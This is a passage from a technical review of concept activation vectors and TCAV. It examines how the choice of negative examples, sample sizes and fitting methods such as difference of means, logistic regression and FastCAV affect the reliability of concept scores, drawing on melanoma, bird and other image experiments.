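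Standardising the files afterwards only partly helps. Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels, then enlarged it to the 224 × 224 their networks required. Accuracy at identifying which collection an image came from fell from 84–87 per cent to 68–72 per cent, still about twice chance.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use rival concepts as negatives. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues took the pictures for every concept from a search engine and compared the concepts with one another. Because all the pictures came from the same source, the source could not explain differences between the concepts.

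### Random or labelled-absent: the melanoma experiment

Nicolson and colleagues tried both random and labelled-absent negatives on their melanoma network. They based the experiment on an earlier skin cancer study that did not make clear which negatives it used. The network was a ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to recognise melanoma in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. Its AUC on validation images was 0.91.

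The concept examples came from derm7pt, another collection of skin images, in which experts have labelled 12 clinical concepts. Each label records whether a feature, such as the visible blood vessels, is regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical) or absent. The team itself labelled three possible confounders: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. They used 70 images per concept and drew random negatives with 30 different seeds, which gave 30 CAVs per concept.

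| Concepts | Negatives | Accuracy of the CAVs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Random | 50–65 |
| Medical | Labelled-absent | 60–75 |
| Possible confounders | Images without the confounder | 80–90 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so some CAVs made with random negatives contained almost no usable information about their concept. Nicolson and colleagues therefore switched to images labelled "absent". They suggest the confounders did better because they are visually simpler.

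The gain from switching may partly reflect how the team measured accuracy. If the test negatives were also random, some of them contained the concept, and correctly detecting it there would have counted as an error. With the concept in 40 per cent of the test negatives, even a perfect detector would score only 80 per cent.

Because "regular" and "irregular" are opposites, Nicolson and colleagues expected their labelled-absent CAVs to point in opposite directions, or at least to be less similar than other pairs. Instead, the CAVs for opposed concepts were often the most similar. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or negative similarity with the CAV for every other concept. The pattern disappeared with random negatives. The team suspects that it arose because the two concepts shared a negative set.

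Simple algebra supports this explanation. Let $m$ be the mean activation of images without visible vessels, $s$ the change when vessels are present, and $d$ the further change when they are irregular, with $-d$ for regular ones. If the negatives are images without vessels, the two difference-of-means vectors are $s + d$ and $s - d$. If $s$ and $d$ are perpendicular, their cosine is

$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2 - \lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert d\rVert^2}$$

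This equals 0.11 when $s$ is about 12 per cent longer than $d$. If a random set contains 20 per cent regular, 20 per cent irregular and 60 per cent absent images, its mean is $m + 0.4s$. The vectors then become $0.6s + d$ and $0.6s - d$, and their cosine falls to −0.38, even though the network and the positives have not changed. This calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not reproduce the experiment, because the percentages are invented and the team used classifier vectors.

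The TCAV scores looked similar with both kinds of negatives and, for many medical concepts, were consistent across layers. Irregular and atypical features had high scores for melanoma, which fits how doctors read them. An analyst who looked only at the scores would probably have taken this agreement as confirmation.

Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless trusted neither set of medical CAVs. The CAVs made with random negatives barely detected their concepts, and the similarities suggested that the CAVs made with labelled-absent negatives did not represent their concepts. The second reason is weaker. A CAV for "regular vessels rather than no vessels" should resemble one for "irregular vessels rather than no vessels", because both include the presence of vessels. The similarity shows that the short labels "regular" and "irregular" are misleading, but the vectors may still be accurate for the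 longer descriptions.

Agreement between the scores is weak evidence because both kinds of negatives can leave the same confounder in place. Irregular features are signs of melanoma, so the positives for "irregular" probably include more melanomas than either negative set. Both CAVs would then point partly towards melanoma and score high for it. If the negatives for irregular vessels were images of regular vessels, the two sets would no longer differ in whether vessels are present, but the analyst would still need to balance the share of melanomas between them.

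### How the negatives affect the average CAV and its spread

A new draw of examples gives a new CAV, so Schnoor and colleagues treat the CAV as a random vector. Besides the mean of a difference-of-means vector, their 2025 paper derives its covariance matrix:

$$E[v] = \mu_C - \mu_N, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}$$

Here $C$ stands for the concept examples and $N$ for the negatives, and each group has a mean activation $\mu$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and $n$ examples. The negatives thus affect both the CAV's average direction and how much it varies between draws. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of negatives "rather arbitrary" and note that earlier work had largely overlooked it. Their definition allows pure noise as negatives, and one of their experiments contrasted the concept "blue" with random static. The resulting CAV can also encode any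 other difference between the blue examples and static.

For an input with gradient $g$, the same formulas give a sensitivity with mean $g \cdot (\mu_C - \mu_N)$ and variance $g^\top \mathrm{Cov}(v)\, g$. The next table shows the results for one input and three pools of negatives. The dot products of $g$ with the positives' activations have mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1, and the sensitivity is roughly normally distributed.

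| Pool of negatives | Mean dot product | Standard deviation | Chance of a positive sensitivity, 50 examples per set | The same, 500 examples per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| B | 0.7 | 3 | 75% | 98% |
| C | 1.1 | 1 | 31% | 6% |

Pool B is more varied than pool A, which makes the sign less reliable, but larger sets mostly correct this. Pool C has a different mean, and larger sets make its negative result more certain. The choice of negatives can therefore change a TCAV result even when the network, positives and class stay the same.

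The covariance formula assumes that the two sets are independent. Matched pairs give a more precise estimate, because subtracting the means cancels whatever the members of a pair share. If the dot products have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both sets and a correlation of $r$ within pairs, the variance of the sensitivity from $n$ pairs is $2\sigma^2(1-r)/n$, compared with $2\sigma^2/n$ for independent sets. With a correlation of 0.9, 50 matched pairs are as precise as 500 independent examples in each set.

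### When each choice is defensible

Random negatives are reasonable when the concept is rare in the pool, the positives come from the same pool, and the question is about the concept as it usually occurs. They suit a first survey of many concepts because they need no extra labels. They are a poor choice when the concept is common in the pool or the claim is about the concept apart from its surroundings.

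Negatives labelled "absent" suit common concepts, provided there are enough of them and "absent" is the intended contrast. In derm7pt, "absent" means the whole feature is missing, so these negatives are the wrong contrast for testing whether a feature is regular.

Rival concepts are the right negatives for a comparative question, such as whether irregular vessels count more towards melanoma than regular ones. Adding or removing a rival can change the score's sign, so any report of the score should name the rivals used. Relative scores can't establish that a concept has no effect.

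Matched negatives are the best choice for a claim about the concept alone, if the analyst can add or remove the concept without changing anything else. This is realistic for a caption, a word in a sentence or a separately recorded guitar track. It is much harder for an irregular blood vessel in a photograph, where the analyst can instead match real images on recorded attributes such as diagnosis, camera and clinic.

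## How many examples are needed, and how should they be divided?

No single number suits every concept. Thirty pictures per concept were enough for Kim and colleagues to find that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts did. This agreed with earlier network-generated pictures of dumbbells, which showed an arm holding the weight. Whether 30 pictures, or the 50 or so of a typical Broden concept, are enough in other cases depends on how strongly the class logit responds to the concept compared with the noise from individual examples.

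For a difference-of-means vector, we can work out the required number. Take the dot product of one input's gradient with the activations of every example. Let $\delta$ be the true gap between the positives' average and the negatives' average, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation within each set. With $n$ examples in each set, the sensitivity has mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. It has the correct sign about 97.7 per cent of the time when the mean is twice the standard deviation, which requires

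$$n = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

| Gap between the sets, in standard deviations | Examples needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 800 |

Thirty pictures per set are therefore enough to detect a gap of about half a standard deviation, and 50 are enough to detect a gap of 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pictures. The result for "arms" suggests a strong effect, so it is a poor guide to how many pictures are needed for weaker concepts.

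### More random negatives steady the CAV

Wenkmann and Garreau asked how many random negatives an analyst should use. They keep the positives fixed and increase the number of negatives, $N$. They measure a CAV's variability by adding up the variances of its entries over repeated draws of negatives. For a difference-of-means vector, the answer is exact:

$$\text{variability} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_R)}{N}$$

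Here $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance matrix of the random examples' activations, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up its diagonal entries, which are the variances of the individual units. Using ten times as many negatives reduces the variance to a tenth.

For logistic regression, they prove that the same rate holds in the limit:

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

As $N$ grows, the CAV $v_N$ approaches a limit $v_\infty$. Its deviations from the limit become normally distributed and shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The variance of each input's sensitivity does the same, because the sensitivity is a dot product with the CAV. The proof rests on four assumptions:

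- The random examples surround the positives' mean in activation space, so every flat boundary through that point has some of them on both sides.
- The classifier's offset $b$ falls in step with the growing imbalance between the sets, so that $Ne^{b}$ approaches a constant.
- The CAV approaches a fixed vector.
- Extreme activations are rare, as they are when activations are bounded or normally distributed.

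The theorem thus assumes that the CAV converges and gives only the rate. It also describes what happens as $N$ grows without limit, whereas real concept datasets often have fewer examples than the layer has units. The experiments are better evidence about datasets of realistic size.

Wenkmann and Garreau used between 10 and 300 negatives. They learned 50 CAVs at each size and repeated the whole procedure ten times. For images, they tested the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in several ImageNet classifiers. For tabular data, they tested "male" and "female" in a small network that predicts income from census records. For text, they tested concepts built from positive, negative and neutral adjectives in two language models on film reviews. They also tested two networks that combine images and text.

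They report that variability falls roughly as $1/N$ in all these settings, but the curves they fitted, of the form $a/N + b$, differ considerably between methods. The table gives values from these curves for one middle layer of the image classifier ResNet-50.

| Method | 10 negatives | 100 negatives | 300 negatives | Reduction from 10 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.735 | 0.083 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
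| Logistic regression | 0.871 | 0.177 | 0.126 | 7-fold |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.789 | 0.518 | 0.498 | 1.6-fold |

An exact $1/N$ law would give a 30-fold reduction. Difference of means comes fairly close to this, but the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code, hardly improves beyond 100 negatives. The cause is unclear, though changing the random starting point of the fit made little difference in a separate test on the census data.

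The layer, the scaling of the activations and the classifier's settings also change the variance at a given $N$. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise analysts to recalibrate their numbers for each new network or implementation. A simple way to do this is to learn a few dozen CAVs at each of two negative-set sizes, such as 50 and 200, and check how much the variance falls.

### Why the score can stay unsteady

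A steadier CAV does not always give a steadier TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau found that, in most of their settings, the variance of the score stopped falling while the variance of the CAV kept falling. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that its sign flips repeatedly.

Suppose that of 100 zebra photographs, 60 have clearly positive sensitivity, 30 have clearly negative sensitivity and 10 are borderline. If a new draw of negative examples pushes all ten borderline photographs the same way, the score is either 0.6 or 0.7, with a variance of 0.0025 if both are equally likely. Using more negative examples makes the fluctuations in the borderline sensitivities smaller, but if the fluctuations remain centred on zero, half of them are still positive.

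This can continue indefinitely only if the sensitivity to the limiting CAV is exactly zero. If the sensitivity is only close to zero, its sign settles once there are enough negatives. A variance that looks flat between 10 and 300 negatives may therefore be falling slowly.

The level at which the variance flattens also matters. With logistic regression, the fitted curve for the ResNet-50 layer levels off at a variance of about 0.0013, a standard deviation of 0.04, which would seldom change a conclusion. For one layer of a text classifier, it levels off at 0.023, a standard deviation of 0.15, which could easily change one. With difference of means, the fitted curve for that text layer falls almost to zero.

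The plateau does not always occur. In the bird experiment by Schnoor and colleagues, the variance of even the ordinary count fell as more images were added, although generally more slowly than $1/N$.

### Counting by degree

To deal with borderline inputs, Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function. An input with strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1, but one with sensitivity near zero counts as about 0.5. For a class with $m$ inputs, their α-TCAV score is

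$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

$S_i$ is the sensitivity of input $i$, and $\tau_i$ is its standard deviation over repeated draws of the concept dataset. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, so it rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at $z = 0$. $\kappa$ sets how steep the rise is. When $\kappa$ is very large, the result is the ordinary TCAV score.

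For a difference-of-means vector, the analyst can estimate $\tau_i$ without redrawing any examples:

$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{s_{+}^2}{n_{+}} + \frac{s_{-}^2}{n_{-}}$$

Here $s_{+}$ is the standard deviation, across the positive examples, of the dot product between each example's activation and the input's gradient, and $s_{-}$ is the same quantity for the negative examples.

Schnoor and colleagues recommend two settings. The first, $\alpha^\dagger$, uses $\kappa = 1$, so each input contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the data and assuming all values were equally plausible beforehand. The second, $\alpha^*$, uses $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ and has the same expected value as multi-run TCAV with $s$ runs, if both methods use the same total number of examples.

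If the standard deviation $\tau_i$ is 0.05, a sensitivity of 0.02 is well within the noise. The ordinary score counts it as 1, $\alpha^\dagger$ as 0.66, and $\alpha^*$ for five runs as 0.58. A sensitivity of 0.2 is four standard deviations from zero, and all three count it as at least 0.97.

### Several runs or one?

The two teams disagree about how to use a fixed number of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random negatives among the runs of multi-run TCAV to get stable scores. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average score falls as $1/s$ for $s$ runs. They divided 2,000 random images into varying numbers of subsets and found that more subsets gave a steadier average.

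Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller subsets make each CAV noisier. They advise learning one CAV from all the examples and using the smooth score. The teams agree that an analyst who wants the vector itself, for instance to remove a shortcut from a network, should learn one CAV from all the examples.

A simple model from *α-TCAV* lets us compare the two approaches. For one input, the sensitivity computed from $N$ examples is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. In this model, $N$ counts positives and negatives together, and $\sigma$ is the noise per example in the combined total. One CAV from all $N$ examples gives an ordinary score with

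$$\text{mean} = p_N = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{variance} = p_N(1-p_N)$$

If the analyst divides the examples into $s$ runs of $n = N/s$, the average score has

$$\text{mean} = p_n = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{p_n(1-p_n)}{s}$$

With 200 positives and 200 negatives separated by a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, as in the table at the start of this section, $N = 400$ and $\mu/\sigma = 0.1$. For one CAV, $\sqrt{400} \times 0.1 = 2$, so the expected score is $\Phi(2) = 0.977$ and the variance is 0.977 × 0.023 = 0.022. For five runs of 80 examples each, $\sqrt{80} \times 0.1 = 0.894$, so the expected score is 0.814 and the variance is 0.814 × 0.186 / 5 = 0.030.

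The next table adds the two smooth scores and a neutral concept, for which $\mu = 0$ and every method has an expected score of 0.5. Without noise, the positive concept would score 1, so the table also gives the mean squared error against 1.

| Method | Expected score, positive concept | Variance, positive concept | Mean squared error, positive concept | Variance, neutral concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
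| One CAV, ordinary count | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.25 |
| Five runs of 80, ordinary count | 0.814 | 0.030 | 0.065 | 0.05 |
| One CAV, smooth score $\alpha^*$ | 0.814 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| One CAV, smooth score $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.921 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.083 |

With the ordinary count, dividing the examples among several runs helps a lot if the concept is neutral, because a single CAV then gives 0 or 1 at random, while the average of five runs is usually in between. But if the concept has a clear effect, dividing the examples increases the variance and pulls the score towards 0.5. In this model, the average of five runs has a lower variance than the score from a single CAV only if the single CAV would get the sign right less than about 97 per cent of the time.

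The smooth score $\alpha^*$ has the same expected value as the five runs and a lower variance in both cases. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, under their model, its variance is never higher than that of the multi-run score, and that this also holds for the score of a whole class. The multi-run score depends on how the examples are divided among the runs, and $\alpha^*$ averages out that randomness. In their test on bird photographs, $\alpha^*$ closely matched the average of five runs and had the lowest variance of the four methods. It also ranked the concepts in nearly the same order as the five runs, so it mainly makes the scores more stable and seldom changes which concept ranks first.

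Smoothing does not fully solve the problem of neutral concepts. With $\alpha^\dagger$, the score of a neutral input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one draw in ten gives a score below 0.05 or above 0.95. Adding examples does not change this, because $\tau_i$ shrinks as fast as the sensitivity does. The variance of $\alpha^*$ for a neutral input also stays the same as $N$ grows. In a real class, the gradients differ between inputs, so averaging over the class cancels some of these fluctuations.

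Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams count. Wenkmann and Garreau use the yes-or-no count when comparing one run with several, and their advice is sensible for an analyst whose software offers only that count. Several runs protect against a confident verdict on a neutral concept, but they understate real effects. If the analyst can compute $\tau_i$, one CAV with a smooth score is the better choice. A single CAV provides no variation between runs for the usual t-test, but $\tau_i$ measures the uncertainty for each input.

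Assuming a fixed supply of negatives is also often unrealistic. When the negatives are random photographs, an analyst can usually use a large new set for every run instead of dividing one set among the runs, so only the positives are scarce.

### Extra negatives cannot replace positives

The formulas for several runs assume that the runs are independent, which requires new positives as well as new negatives for each run. With 50 positives, five independent runs would have only 10 each. Standard TCAV reuses the same positives in every run, so all its runs share the error that comes from those positives.

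Suppose a concept has no effect on a class, so the true sensitivity is zero for every input. For simplicity, let all inputs have the same gradient, and let the dot products have a standard deviation of 1 in both sets. The mean over 50 positives then has a standard error of 0.14. In about a third of positive sets, the error is at least this large in either direction. If the error is +0.14, the results are as follows.

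| Fresh negatives in each run | Average TCAV score over many runs |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.999 |

The correct average is 0.5, but with enough runs a significance test would reject that value in both cases, and the larger negative sets make the false result look even more convincing. The variance that Wenkmann and Garreau measure would be close to zero here, because it includes only the variation between sets of negatives.

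If the positives and negatives have the same spread, 50 positives and 200 negatives estimate the difference of means as precisely as 80 of each. Increasing the negatives to 500 gives the same precision as 91 of each, and an unlimited number of negatives gives the same precision as 100 of each.

The best division also depends on how long each kind of example takes to collect. If a positive takes $c$ times as long as a negative, and the spreads are equal, then using $\sqrt{c}$ negatives per positive gives the most precise vector for a fixed total collection time. For example, if finding and checking a striped photograph takes 25 times as long as adding a random one, the best ratio is five negatives to each positive. If both take equally long, the two sets should be the same size.

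Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of positives without changing how they drew the negatives. More positives generally made the CAV and the sensitivities steadier in images, census data, text and a network that combines images and text. The TCAV scores again behaved less regularly. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a larger positive set can still represent the concept poorly.

Similar examples also add less information than their number suggests. Suppose an analyst cuts $k$ clips from each of several songs, and the dot products of clips from the same song have a correlation of $r$. For the precision of the mean, $n$ such clips are worth only

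$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, 50 clips cut from 10 songs are worth about 15 clips from different songs. Cutting more clips from those same 10 songs can never raise this above 17, whereas 50 clips from 50 unrelated songs count in full. Even those give too narrow a concept if all 50 are folk songs.

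## Does the way the vector is fitted change the damage?

The fitting method changes some of the damage. When the noise in different units is correlated, a classifier vector deviates from the concept direction, while a difference-of-means vector does not. Random label errors affect the two vectors in nearly the same way, and confounders can influence both.

### Why a classifier points away from the concept

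A difference-of-means vector depends only on the centres of the two sets. Logistic regression instead uses every example to find the direction that best separates the sets, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. That direction may not be the one along which the concept moves the activations.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, give an example with two units. The first carries a signal plus noise, and the second carries only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1), although the signal varies along (1, 0). A unit like the second, which is unrelated to the label but helps to cancel noise, is called a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that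 most of the explanation methods it studied give such a variable some importance.

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical way to fit a linear classifier, expresses the effect as a formula. If both groups have Gaussian activations with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best boundary has the normal

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes the noise within each group, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the group means. Multiplying the difference of means by $\Sigma^{-1}$ changes its direction so that noise shared between units cancels. If the noise is equally strong in every unit and uncorrelated between units, $w$ points along the difference of means.

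Suppose the difference of means is (1, 0), each unit's noise has a variance of 1, and the noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.8. Then

$$w = \frac{1}{1-0.8^2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The classifier vector lies about 39 degrees from the difference of means. For an input with gradient (0.5, 1), the sensitivity is +0.5 with the difference of means and 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 with the classifier vector, before scaling that vector to length one. The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

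| Noise correlation | Classifier vector | Angle to the difference of means | Accuracy of the classifier | Sensitivity with the classifier vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | (1, −0.3) | 17° | 70% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 27° | 72% | 0 |
| 0.8 | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 80% | −0.3 |
| 0.95 | (1, −0.95) | 44° | 95% | −0.45 |

The classifier becomes more accurate as its vector turns further from the concept. The angle between them can exceed 45 degrees if one unit is noisier than the other. For example, if the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in the first unit has three times the standard deviation of the noise in the second, the classifier vector is (1, −2.4), about 67 degrees from the concept.

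For TCAV, +0.5 is the correct value here. Adding the concept to an input changes its activations by (1, 0) on average, and a small step in that direction raises the logit. The value −0.3 comes from a step that also lowers the second unit, which adding the concept does not change on average.

### Random label errors leave both directions unchanged

Random label errors shorten the expected difference of means by the factor $1-a-b$ but do not turn it. The same holds for linear discriminant analysis, even though wrong labels also change the covariance matrix. Let $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. Each set is now a mixture of two groups whose means differ by $\Delta$, so mixing adds spread only along that line. With sets of equal size, the average covariance within them becomes

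$$\Sigma + c\,\Delta\Delta^\top, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(1-a) + b(1-b)\right]$$

Inverting this matrix and multiplying by the shortened difference gives

$$(\Sigma + c\,\Delta\Delta^\top)^{-1}(1-a-b)\,\Delta = \frac{1-a-b}{1 + c\,\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\;\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$$

The fraction is a single number, so the vector still points along $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. In the two-unit example, setting $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.05$ raises the variance of the first unit from 1 to 1.1175 and leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged. The classifier vector remains (1, −0.8), which is still 39 degrees off, so the wrong labels have not added to the error. With Gaussian noise and unlimited data, logistic regression also keeps this direction.

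Real concept datasets often break the assumptions behind this result, first by having too few examples. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) tried plain linear discriminant analysis with 60 concept images and 60 random ones, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for a layer with over a million activations. In one such layer, its accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the difference of means, and its vectors learned with different random negatives had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03. In one vision transformer, however, it had the highest accuracy of the six methods tested.

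Each wrong label also has more influence when there are few examples. A classifier that separates its training set perfectly fits the mislabelled examples too, which shifts its boundary. Schmalwasser and colleagues counted the support vectors, the examples that determine a support vector machine's boundary. With 50 images in each set, 52 to 88 per cent of the concept images and 79 to almost 100 per cent of the random images were support vectors, so a mislabelled image will probably be one too.

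Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that most software applies by default, also changes the direction. A ridge penalty, which acts on the squared weights, replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$ in the formula. As $\lambda$ grows, the vector moves from the discriminant direction towards the difference of means. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) describes this path. In the example, $\lambda = 1$ gives (1, −0.4), and the sensitivity becomes +0.1. Random label errors do not change the direction if $\lambda$ is fixed, but an analyst who tunes $\lambda$ on noisy labels may choose a different value and get a different direction.

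Random label errors can also change the direction of a classifier vector if the activations are not Gaussian or if the noise differs between the groups. The result for the difference of means does not depend on Gaussian activations or on the same noise in both groups.

Systematic errors rotate both vectors. Suppose that in the two-unit example the negatives have mean (0, 0) and a quarter of the clips tagged "acoustic guitar" actually feature electric guitar, with mean (0, 1). The difference of means rotates by 18 degrees, to (0.75, 0.25), and the classifier vector rotates by 17 degrees, to about (1, −0.40). By chance, this rotation brings the classifier vector closer to the true direction and gives it a positive sensitivity of 0.1, so two errors can partly cancel.

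### Tests against known directions

Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector in a toy experiment where they knew the right direction. The concept moved two-dimensional activations along (1, 0), and a second source of noise acted along a line that they rotated. The classifier vector turned as the noise rotated, while the difference of means stayed aligned with the concept's direction.

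They also multiplied the first unit's activations by 1,000. This makes the first entry of the difference of means 1,000 times larger but the classifier's first weight 1,000 times smaller, a result they prove for logistic regression without a penalty. Putting all units on a common scale before fitting reduces the problem, but analysts often skip this step.

The scale of a unit can change the sign of the sensitivity computed with a classifier vector. In the example with correlation 0.8, halving the first unit's activations and doubling the weights that the next layer applies to them leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The gradient changes from (0.5, 1) to (1, 1), the difference of means from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), and the classifier vector from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.4). The sensitivity stays at +0.5 with the difference of means, but changes from −0.3 to +0.6 with the classifier vector.

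To test real networks, Pahde and colleagues added the concepts to the images themselves. They stamped a date on 1 per cent of the melanoma photographs in the ISIC 2019 skin collection and brightened a fifth of the hand X-rays from one age group. They also generated synthetic birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape. They took pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept and used the difference between their activations as the true direction.

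In a VGG16 image network, the difference-of-means vectors were closer to this direction in all 13 convolutional layers and for all three collections, while the classifier vectors separated the examples better. Bareeva and colleagues had also found higher cosines for the difference of means on birds and skin lesions. Such tests give the difference of means a slight advantage, since the true direction is a difference of activations too. But TCAV also needs that difference, because it is meant to measure how the logit responds when the concept appears.

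To check the effect on TCAV, Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept that moves activations along (1, 1). The dot product of these two vectors is zero, so the concept can't affect the classifier's output. The difference of means gave a sensitivity of zero for every noise direction, but the vector from a concept classifier gave a positive or negative sensitivity depending on the noise angle.

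They also computed TCAV scores for the part that defines each synthetic bird class, which a network must use because every other part is random. They measured how far each score was from 0.5 and averaged the distances over the ten classes. The difference of means reached the maximum distance of 0.5 in two networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but classifier vectors fell short. In a third network, ResNet18, every method reached the maximum.

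A score of 0 would also count as good on this measure, although it is wrong for a part that identifies the class. The bird test included no part that should have scored 0.5, so it could not reveal whether a method exaggerates scores. The two-dimensional test partly addresses this.

A further experiment used the vectors to remove the date stamp as a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues retrained each network with a penalty on its squared sensitivity to the stamp, then tested it on skin photographs that all carried one:

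| Network | No correction | Support vector machine | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| ResNet18 | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 54% | 61% |

The difference of means gave the highest accuracy in all three networks, but in ResNet18 it lowered accuracy on unstamped photographs from 84 to 76 per cent. For the brightened X-rays in ResNet18, logistic regression did better than the difference of means, with 74 per cent against 67.

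Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested directions between and beyond the two methods. They used pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background always matched the bird during training, and penalised the classifier for relying on the background. To find the background direction, they maximised

$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma$$

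over vectors $v$ of length one. $R^2$ measures how well the activations along $v$ predict the background, $V$ is their variance, and $\gamma$ sets how much the variance counts. At $\gamma = 0$ the result is the discriminant direction, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is the difference of means. For very large $\gamma$ it is the direction in which the activations vary most, whatever the cause.

The discriminant direction did worst, with accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background at only about 61 per cent for a linear classifier and 63 per cent for a non-linear one. Accuracy rose quickly as $\gamma$ increased, levelled off when $\gamma$ was between 1 and 2, and fell at higher values. Fel and colleagues estimated these directions from pictures that showed each bird on both backgrounds, so the kind of bird was not a confounder. They state that the difference of means recovers the concept's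 direction when other factors are controlled.

Classifier vectors are still better for deciding whether a picture contains a concept. Pahde and colleagues give the example of a bottleneck model built on top of an already trained network, where accurate detection matters more than accurate directions.

### What FastCAV assumes and saves

FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the examples, positive and negative, from the mean of the positives, and scales the result to length one. This is the difference of means in another form:

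$$\bar a^{+} - \frac{n_+\bar a^{+} + n_-\bar a^{-}}{n_+ + n_-} = \frac{n_-}{n_+ + n_-}\left(\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}\right)$$

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the vector matches linear discriminant analysis if both groups are Gaussian, the sets are equally large, and the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. The formula shows that the directions match even if the sets differ in size. The researchers call their assumptions strong and expect them to fail often in practice. This is not a problem for TCAV, because the discriminant direction is the wrong one when the noise is correlated.

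FastCAV needs one pass over the activations and was on average 46.4 times as fast as a support vector machine across the networks tested. For ResNet50, computing one CAV took 1.1 seconds with FastCAV and 135 seconds with the support vector machine. At those speeds, 500 runs for one concept and layer take about 9 minutes instead of 19 hours.

The two methods detected concepts about equally well. The cosine between their vectors averaged 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network, which corresponds to angles of 26 to 36 degrees. These are not much less than the 39 degrees that reversed the sign in the two-unit example. In the TCAV comparisons, on classes such as "ladybug" and "zebra", both methods still led to the same conclusions, and the scores usually varied less with FastCAV.

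FastCAV's vectors were also more similar across different sets of random negatives, with average cosines of 0.60 to 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the support vector machine. Part of this similarity comes from reusing the same positives. The shared positives would give an average cosine of about 0.5 even if the "concept" were another random set, so 0.60 is only about 0.1 above that baseline.

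In 2.8 per cent of cases, the two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points, and FastCAV was ahead in nearly two thirds of these. FastCAV's clearest failure was in a late layer of a vision transformer, where it reached 55 per cent accuracy and the support vector machine reached 95 per cent. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that the means of the two sets of examples in that layer are close together relative to the spread of the examples. When the means are that close, the difference between them is mostly noise, and a TCAV score based on it is unreliable.

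### Does better separation mean a better concept?

Earlier attempts to improve CAVs often aimed at better separation. Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, changed the examples themselves before fitting the classifier. They moved every input $x$ a small step in the direction that raises the score of the class $k$ the network already predicts for it:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x h_k(x)\right)$$

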